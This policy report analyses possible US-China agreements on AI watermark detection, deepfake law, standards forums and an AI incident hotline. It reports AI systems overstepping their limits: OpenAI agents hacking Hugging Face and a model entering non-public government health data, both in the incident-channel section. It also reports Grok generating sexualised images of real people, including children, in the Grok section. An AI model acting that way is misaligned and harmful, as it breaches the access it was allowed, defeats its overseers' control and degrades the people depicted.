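A neutral operator would be convenient for platforms, but it would need the trust of every company and both governments. Google is already building a similar detection service for businesses, but Beijing would not consider Google neutral. The service, announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, covers content from Google and from other popular models.

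National detectors would let each side check files in its own country without telling anyone. They need not cost much, at least for text. Li Chen and Kim, who developed another text watermark, estimate that a regulator with the key could check thousands of documents on an ordinary laptop. The obstacle is that neither government would want to give the other its companies' keys, which could be used to forge their marks. A company whose key leaked also could not recall the billions of files it had already marked.

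A registry is the most realistic first step because companies would not have to share their keys. It would publicly list each company's marks, the address and tested error rates of each detector, and a contact for complaints. It would also have to list old versions of the marks. As Gowal and colleagues explain, a company can update its decoder at any time, but files with the old mark stay in circulation, so the company has to keep detecting every version it has used.

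False flags accumulate as a registry adds detectors. If a platform checks each file with 20 detectors, and each independently flags 0.1 per cent of unmarked files by mistake, about 2 per cent of unmarked files will trigger at least one detector. If each detector's error rate is 1 per cent, the total rises to 18 per cent. To keep the total at 0.1 per cent, each detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 5 unmarked files in 100,000, which would make all of them miss more marked files. The registry should therefore limit the combined false-flag rate of all its detectors.

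The two sides could run the detector on sensitive files in an enclave, as in a sealed model test, so that the company would not see the video and the official would not see the key. Each side would still have to trust the chips, but the slowness of some enclaves would matter less, because finding a text watermark takes much less computing than running a frontier model.

### Models that anyone can download

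A duty to add watermarks works well when a company runs the model on its own computers, but badly when it publishes the weights, because whoever downloads them decides whether to add a mark. SynthID's image encoder is separate from the image model, and its text version is a setting in the software around a language model. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* notes that many publicly available models still produce unmarked content.

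Researchers have built watermarks into image generators, so users do not need a separate program. But Gowal and colleagues think the security of open models needs more work, because an attacker can study every part of them.

Unmarked models matter more than their share of images suggests. If 30 per cent of AI images came from models without marks, a perfect detector would find 70 per cent of all AI images but a much smaller share of the dangerous ones, because people who want to deceive can choose an unmarked model. The Next Web (2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude's text mark, and expects it to catch honest users and miss those trying to avoid detection.

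Watermarking open models could easily become a dispute between the United States and China, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights while the top American models are closed. American negotiators might ask that open models carry marks nobody can remove. No developer can promise that today, so the demand would amount to a ban on open release, and China would almost certainly refuse. But if no rule covered open models, American companies could fairly complain that the duty to watermark fell mainly on them.

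A workable rule would apply where companies still have control. A developer could publish its model with marking software switched on by default and put the detector in the registry. Many users never change default settings, so this would cover a lot of harmless content. Cloud companies that run open models for customers could mark the output on their servers, as OpenAI does with its own models. That would also cover people whose computers are too weak to run a large model themselves.

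Platforms could add their own watermark to any upload that its maker declares to be AI-made, so that later copies keep that information. They should not do this with content they merely suspect, because a mistaken flag would be almost impossible to remove. Cameras can also sign genuine recordings, as Google's Pixel 10 phone already does for photographs. This works regardless of which AI models are in circulation. A missing signature would not prove that a photograph is fake, because most cameras in use do not sign their pictures.

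### What an agreement should specify

Drafters could start with the criteria in a European Commission (2026) study of text marking. The study assessed whether techniques distinguish AI text from human text, survive editing, work consistently, resist forgery, are easy for outsiders to check and interpret, and could fit into one detection system for all providers. An agreement between rivals would have to turn these criteria into numbers and procedures.

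The agreement should first state the false-flag rate, then the share of marked items that a detector must catch at that rate. It needs both figures because a detector that flags everything catches every marked item. It should give the catch rate for unaltered files and for files after specified everyday changes, such as compression and cropping. For text, it should also specify the language and length. Anthropic had published neither error rate for its text watermark when The Next Web looked in August.

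Companies must also report how often their detectors give no clear answer. Google's detector for SynthID text can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". Including "uncertain" is sensible, but a company could make its error rates look better by returning it for every difficult file. Platforms should treat "uncertain" as no result.

The test set has to be large enough to confirm the promised rate of false flags. If a detector makes no false flags on n unmarked items, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true false-flag rate is below 3/n. Confirming a rate below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 items with no false flags, and confirming one below 3 in 100,000 takes about 100,000. Each country should supply half the items, including material common on its own platforms, such as Chinese calligraphy or Indian film posters, because a detector tuned on American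 photographs may behave differently on them. Each should keep some of its items secret until the test. Testers should repeat the test whenever a company changes its mark or its detector.

People whose work a platform wrongly flags need a way to appeal. The artists on Rednote who broadcast themselves at work had to prove their innocence to a platform in their own country, and someone flagged by a foreign detector would be in a worse position. The platform should tell the user which detector and version produced the flag. It should have a person review the case within a fixed time, accept evidence such as drafts or an original camera file, and pass any correction to other platforms that copied the notice. At 130,000 wrong flags a day, no platform could have a person review every case, so platforms may have to apply automatic notices only to files with very high detector scores.

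The agreement should limit what a detector result can be used to prove. A positive result means that a system using that mark probably made or edited at least part of the file. It does not show who did it, whether the content is false or whether anyone meant to deceive. A negative result should never count as proof that something is real. If police searched 100 million human-written posts with a detector that has a false-flag rate of 3 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them, so the false-flag rate is not the chance that an accused person is innocent.

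Police could reasonably use a positive result to open an inquiry or to ask an AI company for records, but a court should require other evidence before convicting anyone. The company may be able to supply some. Gowal and colleagues describe storing a compact fingerprint of each generated image, which would expose a forged mark because the image carrying it would match nothing in the database. The database costs money, becomes less accurate as it grows and records what people created, so the company should delete entries after a set period.

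A stricter rule should apply to governments, because they have the strongest motive to dismiss genuine footage as AI-made. The agreement could require each state to give the other the file, the detector's version and the score, and to let an independent laboratory repeat the check, before it officially calls a recording fake because of a watermark.

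## Drawing a common line on deepfakes

Even a perfect detector could only establish that AI made an image or recording. Whether a court should punish anyone for it depends on its content and how people use it. "Deepfake" can mean a nude image of a schoolgirl, a cloned voice on the phone, a forged order from a general or a joke about a president. Governments may agree on how to treat the nude image but not the joke.

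Their general definitions differ. China's deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes made with AI, even if the content fools nobody. India's 2026 amendment depends instead on how the content appears to the viewer. Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* explains that it covers sound and images that appear real and are "indistinguishable" from a real person or event, but not plain text or good-faith editing. The EU's AI Act uses a similar test, whether content would falsely appear authentic. The United States has no general federal definition. A treaty that banned "deepfakes" without defining them would therefore mean something different in each place.

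### Sexual images of children

Sexual deepfakes of children are the easiest subject to agree on. All four jurisdictions treat sexual images of children as a serious crime, the child's consent is irrelevant, and the exceptions are mostly for police work. China applies its general ban on obscene material, with harsher treatment when minors appear, and its law on protecting minors also forbids possession. A 2011 EU directive covers "realistic images" of a child. Since 2019, India's definition has included computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child.

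American law covers altered images of an identifiable child but is less settled on images of children who do not exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors, partly because making them had harmed no child. Congress passed a narrower law the next year that relies largely on obscenity rules. A common text could cover every image of a real child and leave wholly invented children to national law. This approach would have a significant gap, because investigators often cannot tell whether a child in an AI-made image exists.

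Model testers need an exception too. Someone who checks whether an image generator will produce this material may commit a crime if it does. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows such testing where national law provides a defence. Without similar protection, an institute that tested a foreign image model under a joint agreement could break the law in its own country.

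### Sexual images of adults

The four jurisdictions also restrict sexual images of adults made without consent, but in quite different ways.

| | China | United States | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Obscene material, and forged likenesses that violate a person's rights | Nude or sexual image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one | Realistic nude or sexual image, video or audio | Synthetic content that looks real and shows nudity or sex |
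| Intent | A profit motive makes the obscenity offence more serious | Knowing publication, plus intended or actual harm | For users of a tool, the purpose of making such material | Not needed for removal |
| Consent | Needed to edit a face or voice, but no excuse for obscenity | Must cover publication, not just creation | Must be explicit and cover that particular creation or change | Victim can demand removal; consent does not excuse obscenity |
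| Exceptions | Few | Matters of public concern, police work, medicine, court cases | Cartoonish bodies, medicine, edits that expose nothing more | Good-faith editing |
| Who must act | AI services and platforms | Publishers and platforms | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems; platforms under a separate law | Platforms and AI services |
| Removal time | At once on discovery | 48 hours after a valid request | No fixed number of hours | 2 hours after a victim's complaint, 3 after an official order |

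The American *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an adult who did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed, in public or for business, what the image shows. The image must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must have intended to cause harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

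Since May 2026, platforms have had a separate duty to remove intimate images published without consent. The person shown sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that its publication was not consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped copy may need a new request because it is not identical. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites when the duty took effect, according to Newsroom America. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

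The removal duty is broader than the crime because a request does not have to show harm and there is no exception for matters of public concern. The law also protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, but not one that mistakenly keeps unlawful material up, so deleting is the safe choice. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual images are a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". That seems too strong for a rule about nude images. Still, a request to remove a news photograph of a topless protest would have a good chance of succeeding.

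The EU's new ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, targets AI systems. A company may not supply a system intended for making such images, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them without major technical changes, unless the general system has reasonable safeguards. The ban on use covers professional users, but the AI Act does not apply to someone who privately "undresses" a classmate's photo. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sharing such images when the sharing is likely to cause serious harm.

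Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). An undressing app with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites may have no European office or assets to pursue.

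The American definition has a loophole that a common text should avoid. If a forgery must be indistinguishable from a real image, a publisher might escape the rule by writing "AI-generated" across it, though the humiliation would be much the same. The EU's rule sets a better test, under which the face, voice or body must look credible, even if the setting is unrealistic. A treaty should add that a label is no defence.

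The removal times differ widely but are fairly easy to reconcile. India's August statement, reported in *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), gives platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after a notice, down from 36, and two hours to resolve sensitive complaints. A platform that gets 1,000 complaints an hour can have up to 48,000 waiting under a 48-hour limit, but only 2,000 under a two-hour limit. The shorter limit helps victims, since copies spread quickly, but leaves little time to check whether a complaint is honest. Two states could agree on a maximum of 48 hours for sexual images, let either set a shorter limit at home, and require platforms to offer an appeal. Wrongly hiding a nude image for a day does little damage compared with the harm that wrongly hiding a political video the day before a vote could do.

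### The Grok affair

In January 2026, different governments faced the same sexual deepfakes. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of his social media platform X. From late December, users could reply to a photograph of a real person with a short instruction, and Grok would publish an altered version. It removed clothes from people, including children, and put them in sexual poses.

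AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied what Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January. More than half the images of people showed them in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, counting sexualised images that appeared to show children. So "at least" is too strong, and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

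The first reactions took days. India demanded that X remove the images, and X reportedly deleted more than 600 accounts and blocked over 3,500 posts (The Standard). By 6 January, officials in Britain, France, Malaysia and the EU had also condemned Grok or demanded action (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, the first countries to block it (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California announced one on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January (The Herald, *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026).

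X first put the responsibility on users, saying on 6 January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it (Global Government Forum, *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images*). By 15 January it had told Ofcom that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that the platform was still hosting explicit images.

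The slower investigations have yet to produce a decision. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and said it had made no findings on the duties it set aside. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The EU's case was also undecided in early December. A regulator that relied on X's own risk reports would have had no warning. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the EU's Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as "low risk".

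The affair shows that governments with very different approaches to regulating speech, such as those of Indonesia, India, Britain and California, can quickly agree that something is intolerable. But their reasons differed. India's ministry complained of "derogatory or vulgar" images of women, which is partly an argument about decency. The European argument is about consent. If a woman had asked Grok for a nude picture of herself and posted it, European law might have allowed it, while Indonesian law probably would not have. A common rule should therefore cover sexual images made without consent and leave each state its own obscenity laws.

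China already blocks X, so it had no decision to make about Grok, though its laws suggest it would have objected too. A harder test would be a Chinese app producing the same kind of images of American women, with American police asking Beijing for the users' names.

Enforcement can also cause a dispute between states even when the subject is easy to agree on. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to reduce enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The US has its own law against these images, but the administration may still see a large European fine on X as an attack on an American company.

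The new bans would also not cover many of the Grok images. The American law applies only to images that show sexual activity or exposed intimate parts, and the European Union likewise excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. A fake of a woman in a transparent bikini might be covered, but one of her in an ordinary bikini would not be, although she might find it just as humiliating.

### What the UN Convention against Cybercrime covers

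The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, already covers sexual images. It drew 72 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia, Britain and the EU. The United States and India did not sign there. The convention is open for signature until the end of 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Signing alone does not oblige a state to change its criminal law, and ratifications came slowly in the first months.

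Article 14 requires states to criminalise making, sharing and possessing sexual material that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under 18. This wording is broad enough to cover AI-made images, but a state may limit the crime to material that shows an existing person. That limit would exclude material showing invented children, as American courts might require.

Article 16 covers sharing intimate images of adults without consent, but it does not clearly cover deepfakes. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was private when it was made and in which the person still had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A stolen bedroom video fits this definition, but a nude that Grok made from a holiday photo does not, because no private moment took place. States can pass broader laws, and some lawyers may read the definition's phrase "made by any means" broadly enough to include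 deepfakes. But a government that refused to help with a deepfake case would have a reasonable argument, so a US-China text would need to mention AI-made images explicitly.

The main human-rights objection concerns the convention's rules on evidence. States can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and each state decides which acts carry such a sentence. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups warned that a government could make criticism a serious crime and then ask other states to help identify the critic. Supporters point to a clause against using the convention to suppress freedom of expression. States may also refuse requests in several situations, including when the act is not a crime in their own country. But these protections depend on the willingness of the state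 receiving the request to use them, and a friendly government might hand over the evidence anyway.

A deepfake agreement can reduce this danger by requiring help only with the acts it defines. If China asked who had made a satirical video, the agreement would not require the United States to answer.

### Fraud and impersonation

Countries can punish deepfake fraud without defining a deepfake, because the crime is deceiving someone to take their money, whether the thief uses a cloned voice, a forged letter or a disguise. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. China has a general fraud offence and a 2022 law on telephone and online fraud, India punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer, and every EU country has its own fraud law. Article 13 of the cybercrime convention covers deception through a computer system that causes a loss of property, which would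 include a voice-clone scam.

Intent is essential in all of them. Unlike with sexual images, the consent of the person imitated is no defence. A man who lets his cousin clone his voice to trick their grandmother is an accomplice. Satire is rarely a defence either, because it does not usually involve asking viewers to transfer money.

For fraud, speed matters more than the definition of a deepfake. In a 2023 case from Baotou in northern China, a caller used face-swapping on a video call to pose as a businessman's friend and took 4.3 million yuan within ten minutes. Police and the bank stopped about 3.4 million of it. A 48-hour removal rule would have been useless because there was no post to remove. The agreement should instead specify how quickly police must pass a request to a bank or telephone company abroad, ideally within an hour, and who handles requests at night.

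The laws differ more on copying a person's voice or likeness when no theft is involved. China's Civil Code forbids forging a person's likeness in ways that violate their rights and gives the voice similar protection. The proposed American NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right over AI copies of a voice or likeness and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill on reporting and removing deepfakes, though several senators had raised free-speech concerns, as Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports. A first agreement does not need to settle who owns a person's voice.

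### Fakes of officials in a crisis

In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were fighting, an altered video showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. A similar fake of a Chinese or American officer during a collision at sea could push one side to respond before anyone had checked it. Both governments have good reason to prevent this, but their laws differ widely.

China can imprison people for inventing reports of disasters, epidemics or police emergencies and spreading them online, for up to seven years if the consequences are serious. Its deep synthesis provisions require services to correct false information made with their tools, keep records and report it to the authorities. In 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write a story about a train crash that never happened.

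American law is much narrower. It criminalizes pretending to be a federal officer and acting in that role, as well as some hoaxes about attacks. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that criminalized lying about receiving a military medal, and the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The EU relies mainly on disclosure and emergency duties for the largest platforms. India can order platforms to remove content within three hours.

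Under the Chinese approach, officials can punish someone for a message they consider false, and they may be wrong. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading untrue statements after he warned colleagues about a dangerous illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after he died of the disease.

Two states could instead agree on a rule against forged sources. A video in which a fake general announces an attack is forged whether or not an attack is coming. The rule would not have applied to Li Wenliang, because he wrote in his own name. Nobody would have to decide whether a government was telling the truth about the emergency, which was the problem that ruled out a common test for persuasion.

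An official who regrets a genuine remark can call the recording a forgery, and the official's own government may hold the only original. For this reason, and because American courts might reject a broadly defined crime, it seems better to leave crisis fakes out of a common criminal definition at first. Each government could instead promise to tell the other quickly whether it considers a recording of its own officials genuine, and to share the original where it can. This would help most when both sides want to calm things down.

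### Elections and satire

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". California soon passed two laws on election deepfakes. One banned the malicious distribution of deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote, and allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text on screen, which Kohls said would fill his whole video. The other required large platforms to remove such content within 72 hours of a report.

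In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down both. The platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post. The other law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it restricted speech based on its content when California had less restrictive options, such as answering a false video with a true one. This argument is strong when an advertisement runs months before a vote, but weaker when a fake appears on the last evening and no reply can reach everyone.

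A district court's judgment does not bind other courts, but it shows how little an American negotiator can promise. Under *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Even rules on sexual deepfakes can be challenged in court. In July 2026, xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on undressing technology. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun xAI's tool but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A common text is therefore safer if it prohibits what people do with an image and leaves bans on tools to each country.

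The EU allows political deepfakes but requires disclosure. For obviously satirical work, the notice must not spoil the viewer's enjoyment. China's provisions forbid deep synthesis content that endangers national security or damages the country's image, which could cover almost any unwelcome parody. Chinese courts also convict people of a vague offence called "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed hospitals and streets in Wuhan, was sentenced to four years in prison for it in 2020. Prosecutors accused her of spreading false information, although her videos were real. If China promised in an international agreement to act against "false political content", it would be able to present such prosecutions as compliance.

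India shows that the danger extends beyond one-party states. *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes two legal routes for removing posts, one for blocking content on listed grounds and a broader one for "unlawful" content. Officials send many notices through Sahyog, a contested online portal. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, 194 times as many as a year earlier. That total does not show how many items were political or AI-made, and some removals surely protected people from scams. But *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes removals of posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little explanation or chance to appeal. A three-hour deadline makes this worse because it gives platforms almost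 no time to question an order.

### A narrow definition

The four legal systems overlap enough to define a shared crime on only two subjects, sexual images and fraud. A draft might read as follows.

A prohibited deepfake is a live or recorded image, video or sound that AI has made or altered, that realistically depicts the face, body or voice of an identifiable real person, and that someone knowingly:

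- (a) publishes or sends to others, if it shows the person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent to its publication; or
- (b) uses to make someone believe that the person depicted is really speaking or acting, in order to obtain money, property or access to an account or computer system.

Labelling the content as AI-made is no defence under (a). Consent is no defence under (b), or under (a) if the person is under 18. The definition does not cover medical use, evidence for police or courts, authorised safety testing or, for adults, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. No state has to help another investigate anything outside (a) and (b).

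A scammer in Guangdong might call a retired teacher in Ohio and use a clone of her grandson's voice to beg for bail money. Part (b) applies as soon as he uses the voice to try to get money, even if she hangs up. If he had used the voice of an invented bank clerk, the call would not be a deepfake under this text because the clerk is not a real person, but ordinary fraud law would still apply. A live call may leave no recording, so the police would have to rely on telephone, bank and AI company records for evidence.

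Suppose a student in Lyon posts a fake nude of a classmate, with "AI" in the corner. Part (a) applies despite the label, and if she is 16, it would apply even with her consent. For adults, the American law requires intended or actual harm. The United States might want to keep that condition, which the cybercrime convention also allows. The definition does not cover an image the student makes and shows to nobody, or a fake of her in a bikini. States could go further at home, but criminalising every unwanted swimsuit picture across borders would be hard to defend in an American court, and such a rule could easily be abused in other countries.

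The last case is a parody of a leader, such as a video of Xi Jinping or Donald Trump singing about his own failures in a perfect copy of his voice. The video is neither sexual nor an attempt to steal, so the definition excludes it even if a million people think it is real. China could still punish the maker at home, but could not use the agreement to get the maker's name from an American company. The drawback is that the definition would also exclude a realistic fake of either man announcing a war.

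Sexual satire is the hardest case. In July 2025, the American comedy series *South Park* showed a deepfake of a naked Trump stumbling through a desert, whose talking penis had cartoon eyes. The exclusion for physically impossible bodies would probably exempt it. A realistic pornographic fake of a female candidate would stay prohibited, even if its maker called it political comment. American courts might insist on an exception for matters of public concern, as in the Take It Down Act. If so, the text should state that holding public office does not by itself make a person's naked body a matter of public concern.

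## Choosing a forum and handling breaches

The deepfake definition, the common test and the shared label field could each go into a separate document. Two presidents can agree on a warning line quickly, but a file format is of little use until companies in many countries adopt it.

### Five places to write an agreement

| Forum | Members | Speed | Binding force | American attitude | Chinese attitude |
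|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China text | Two | Weeks or months, if both leaders want it | Anything from parallel statements to a treaty | Accepts dialogue, rejects a central authority | Willing, but not as a substitute for the UN |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including both countries' | Usually 18 months to 3 years per standard | Voluntary | Active; runs the secretariat | Active |
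| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 194 states, with companies taking part | Months to years | Its technical recommendations are voluntary | Generally prefers industry-led bodies | Very active |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Yearly reports and meetings | None | Voted against the panel's membership | Wants the UN to be the main channel |
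| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not settled | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of interest | Its own proposal |

A bilateral text is the fastest option, but parallel statements by two governments are easy to break. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. They set out no way to check this, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

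China wants other forums too. When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue marked a change in China's position, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

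The United States and China have both supported a UN text that encourages content labelling. The United States drafted General Assembly resolution 78/265, China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. It encourages tools that work across borders and help people tell where content came from, including "watermarking or labelling", where feasible and appropriate. The resolution covers only non-military AI, specifies no format and is not binding. A drafter could still borrow its wording for a preamble, since neither government could easily dismiss the idea as foreign.

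American support for UN work on AI has since fallen. When the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel summarises evidence and cannot set rules, so it could be a good place to publish research on test methods but not to settle a dispute about a test.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, suit the label field better. A draft standard generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither Washington nor Beijing has a veto. C2PA has already taken its specification to ISO. The ITU's joint project with both bodies on media authenticity has published a map of existing standards, and the project could add a table for translating China's AIGC line into other formats.

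The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 with a headquarters in Shanghai, is a poor forum for rivals because one of them designed it. It could still affect the negotiations. Asia Times reported that China's AI partnerships include 28 countries, and if those countries adopted the AIGC line, Western platforms would have a stronger commercial reason to read it.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

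A government can write a standard into law, as China did with its labelling standard. The EU presumes that a company following an officially listed "harmonised" standard meets the matching legal requirements. A government can also require the standard in its own purchases. If a ministry buys only cameras that sign their pictures, manufacturers may add signing to every model because running two production lines costs more.

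Trade rules add some pressure to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers, a member that regulates a product must generally base its rule on a relevant international standard, unless that standard would not achieve the member's legitimate aim. Peru used this provision in 2002 to defeat an EU rule that stopped it selling its fish as sardines, although an international food standard allowed the name.

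The agreement covers goods, however, so it might apply to a phone with a built-in labelling program but probably not to an online video generator. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing. Purchasing and domestic law will matter more for AI labels than the agreement will.

### Do states rig standards for their own firms?

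In 2003 China ordered that wireless equipment sold there use WAPI, a Chinese encryption standard. Part of the standard was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get that part only by working with selected Chinese companies, some of which were competitors. China suspended the order in 2004 under American pressure. In 2006, national standards bodies rejected WAPI as an international standard and approved a rival standard from an engineering association based in the United States.

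The United States has also abused the process, though more to help its intelligence agencies than its companies. In 2005, ISO and IEC published a standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers later showed that its designer could have kept a key for predicting its output, and documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had done so. In 2018, ISO delegates refused to adopt two more NSA designs.

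WAPI failed partly because experts from other countries could vote against it, but the random-number generator passed the same kind of process. Committees therefore offer some protection against a state that favours its own firms, but much less against a hidden technical flaw. A common label field should have a fully public specification and require no licence fee. Before anyone adopts it, at least one Chinese and one American company should each write a program from the specification and show that it can read the other's files.

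### Designing the incident channel

The incident channel needs only working rules from the two governments, not a standards committee. The table separates what the governments have said from rules they could adopt.

| Item | What the governments have said | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The US proposed incidents that threaten national security; the joint commitment defines nothing | An AI system acts without authorisation on computers in the other country, or probably will |
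| Sender | Nothing public | Trained duty officers in each capital, day and night |
| Time | Promptly, according to Bessent | Within one hour of the government learning of it |
| Contents | Nothing public | A one-page form, with "unknown" as a permitted answer |
| Receiver | Nothing public | Acknowledge within 15 minutes, then protect its own networks and ask questions |

All five are unsettled. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

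The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, with one office in each capital. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes a 24-hour secure line that carries short messages in fixed formats. She expects that writing such formats for AI would force the two governments to think through technical and organisational problems. But the nuclear offices report on weapons that governments own, whereas private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. Some of this year's break-ins became public only because the companies reported them.

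The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident fits AI better. It followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet government admitted only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. A state must report an accident at once if radioactive material may reach and endanger another country, even if a private company runs the facility. The notice includes the time, place, likely cause and protective measures. The United States and China are both parties.

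That convention works with private operators because nuclear plants need licences and must report accidents to a regulator. AI reporting rules are much less consistent. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. California gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Al-Sayed notes that Washington relies largely on voluntary cooperation. If governments had to notify each other within an hour of receiving a report, that hour could therefore start two weeks after the incident. Each state would need to require its leading developers to report incidents to it within a few hours.

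Even a good hotline is useless if nobody answers it. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon.

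Officials may refuse to answer because they have no instructions or because silence shows displeasure, and better telephones would not solve either problem. Duty officers on the AI channel should therefore only have to confirm that a message has arrived, which commits their government to nothing. The two sides should also exchange test messages every day to find failures before an emergency. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two governments need a habit of talking.

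#### What should trigger a warning

Three incidents from 2026 show how much depends on the trigger. The American proposal might not cover July's hack of Hugging Face by 700 OpenAI agents, because the victim was a company and no government secrets were at stake. The rule in the table would cover it only if some of the affected computers were in China. Negotiators should probably extend the rule to services that many companies in the other country rely on. Chinese laboratories publish their models on Hugging Face, so they would want to know whether anyone had altered the files.

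In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records. Australia needed a warning, although China had no clear need for one. In *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, Sedensky (2026) reports that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks other countries may copy the US-China mechanism. Until they do, the agreement should at least state that the bilateral channel never replaces a warning to the affected country.

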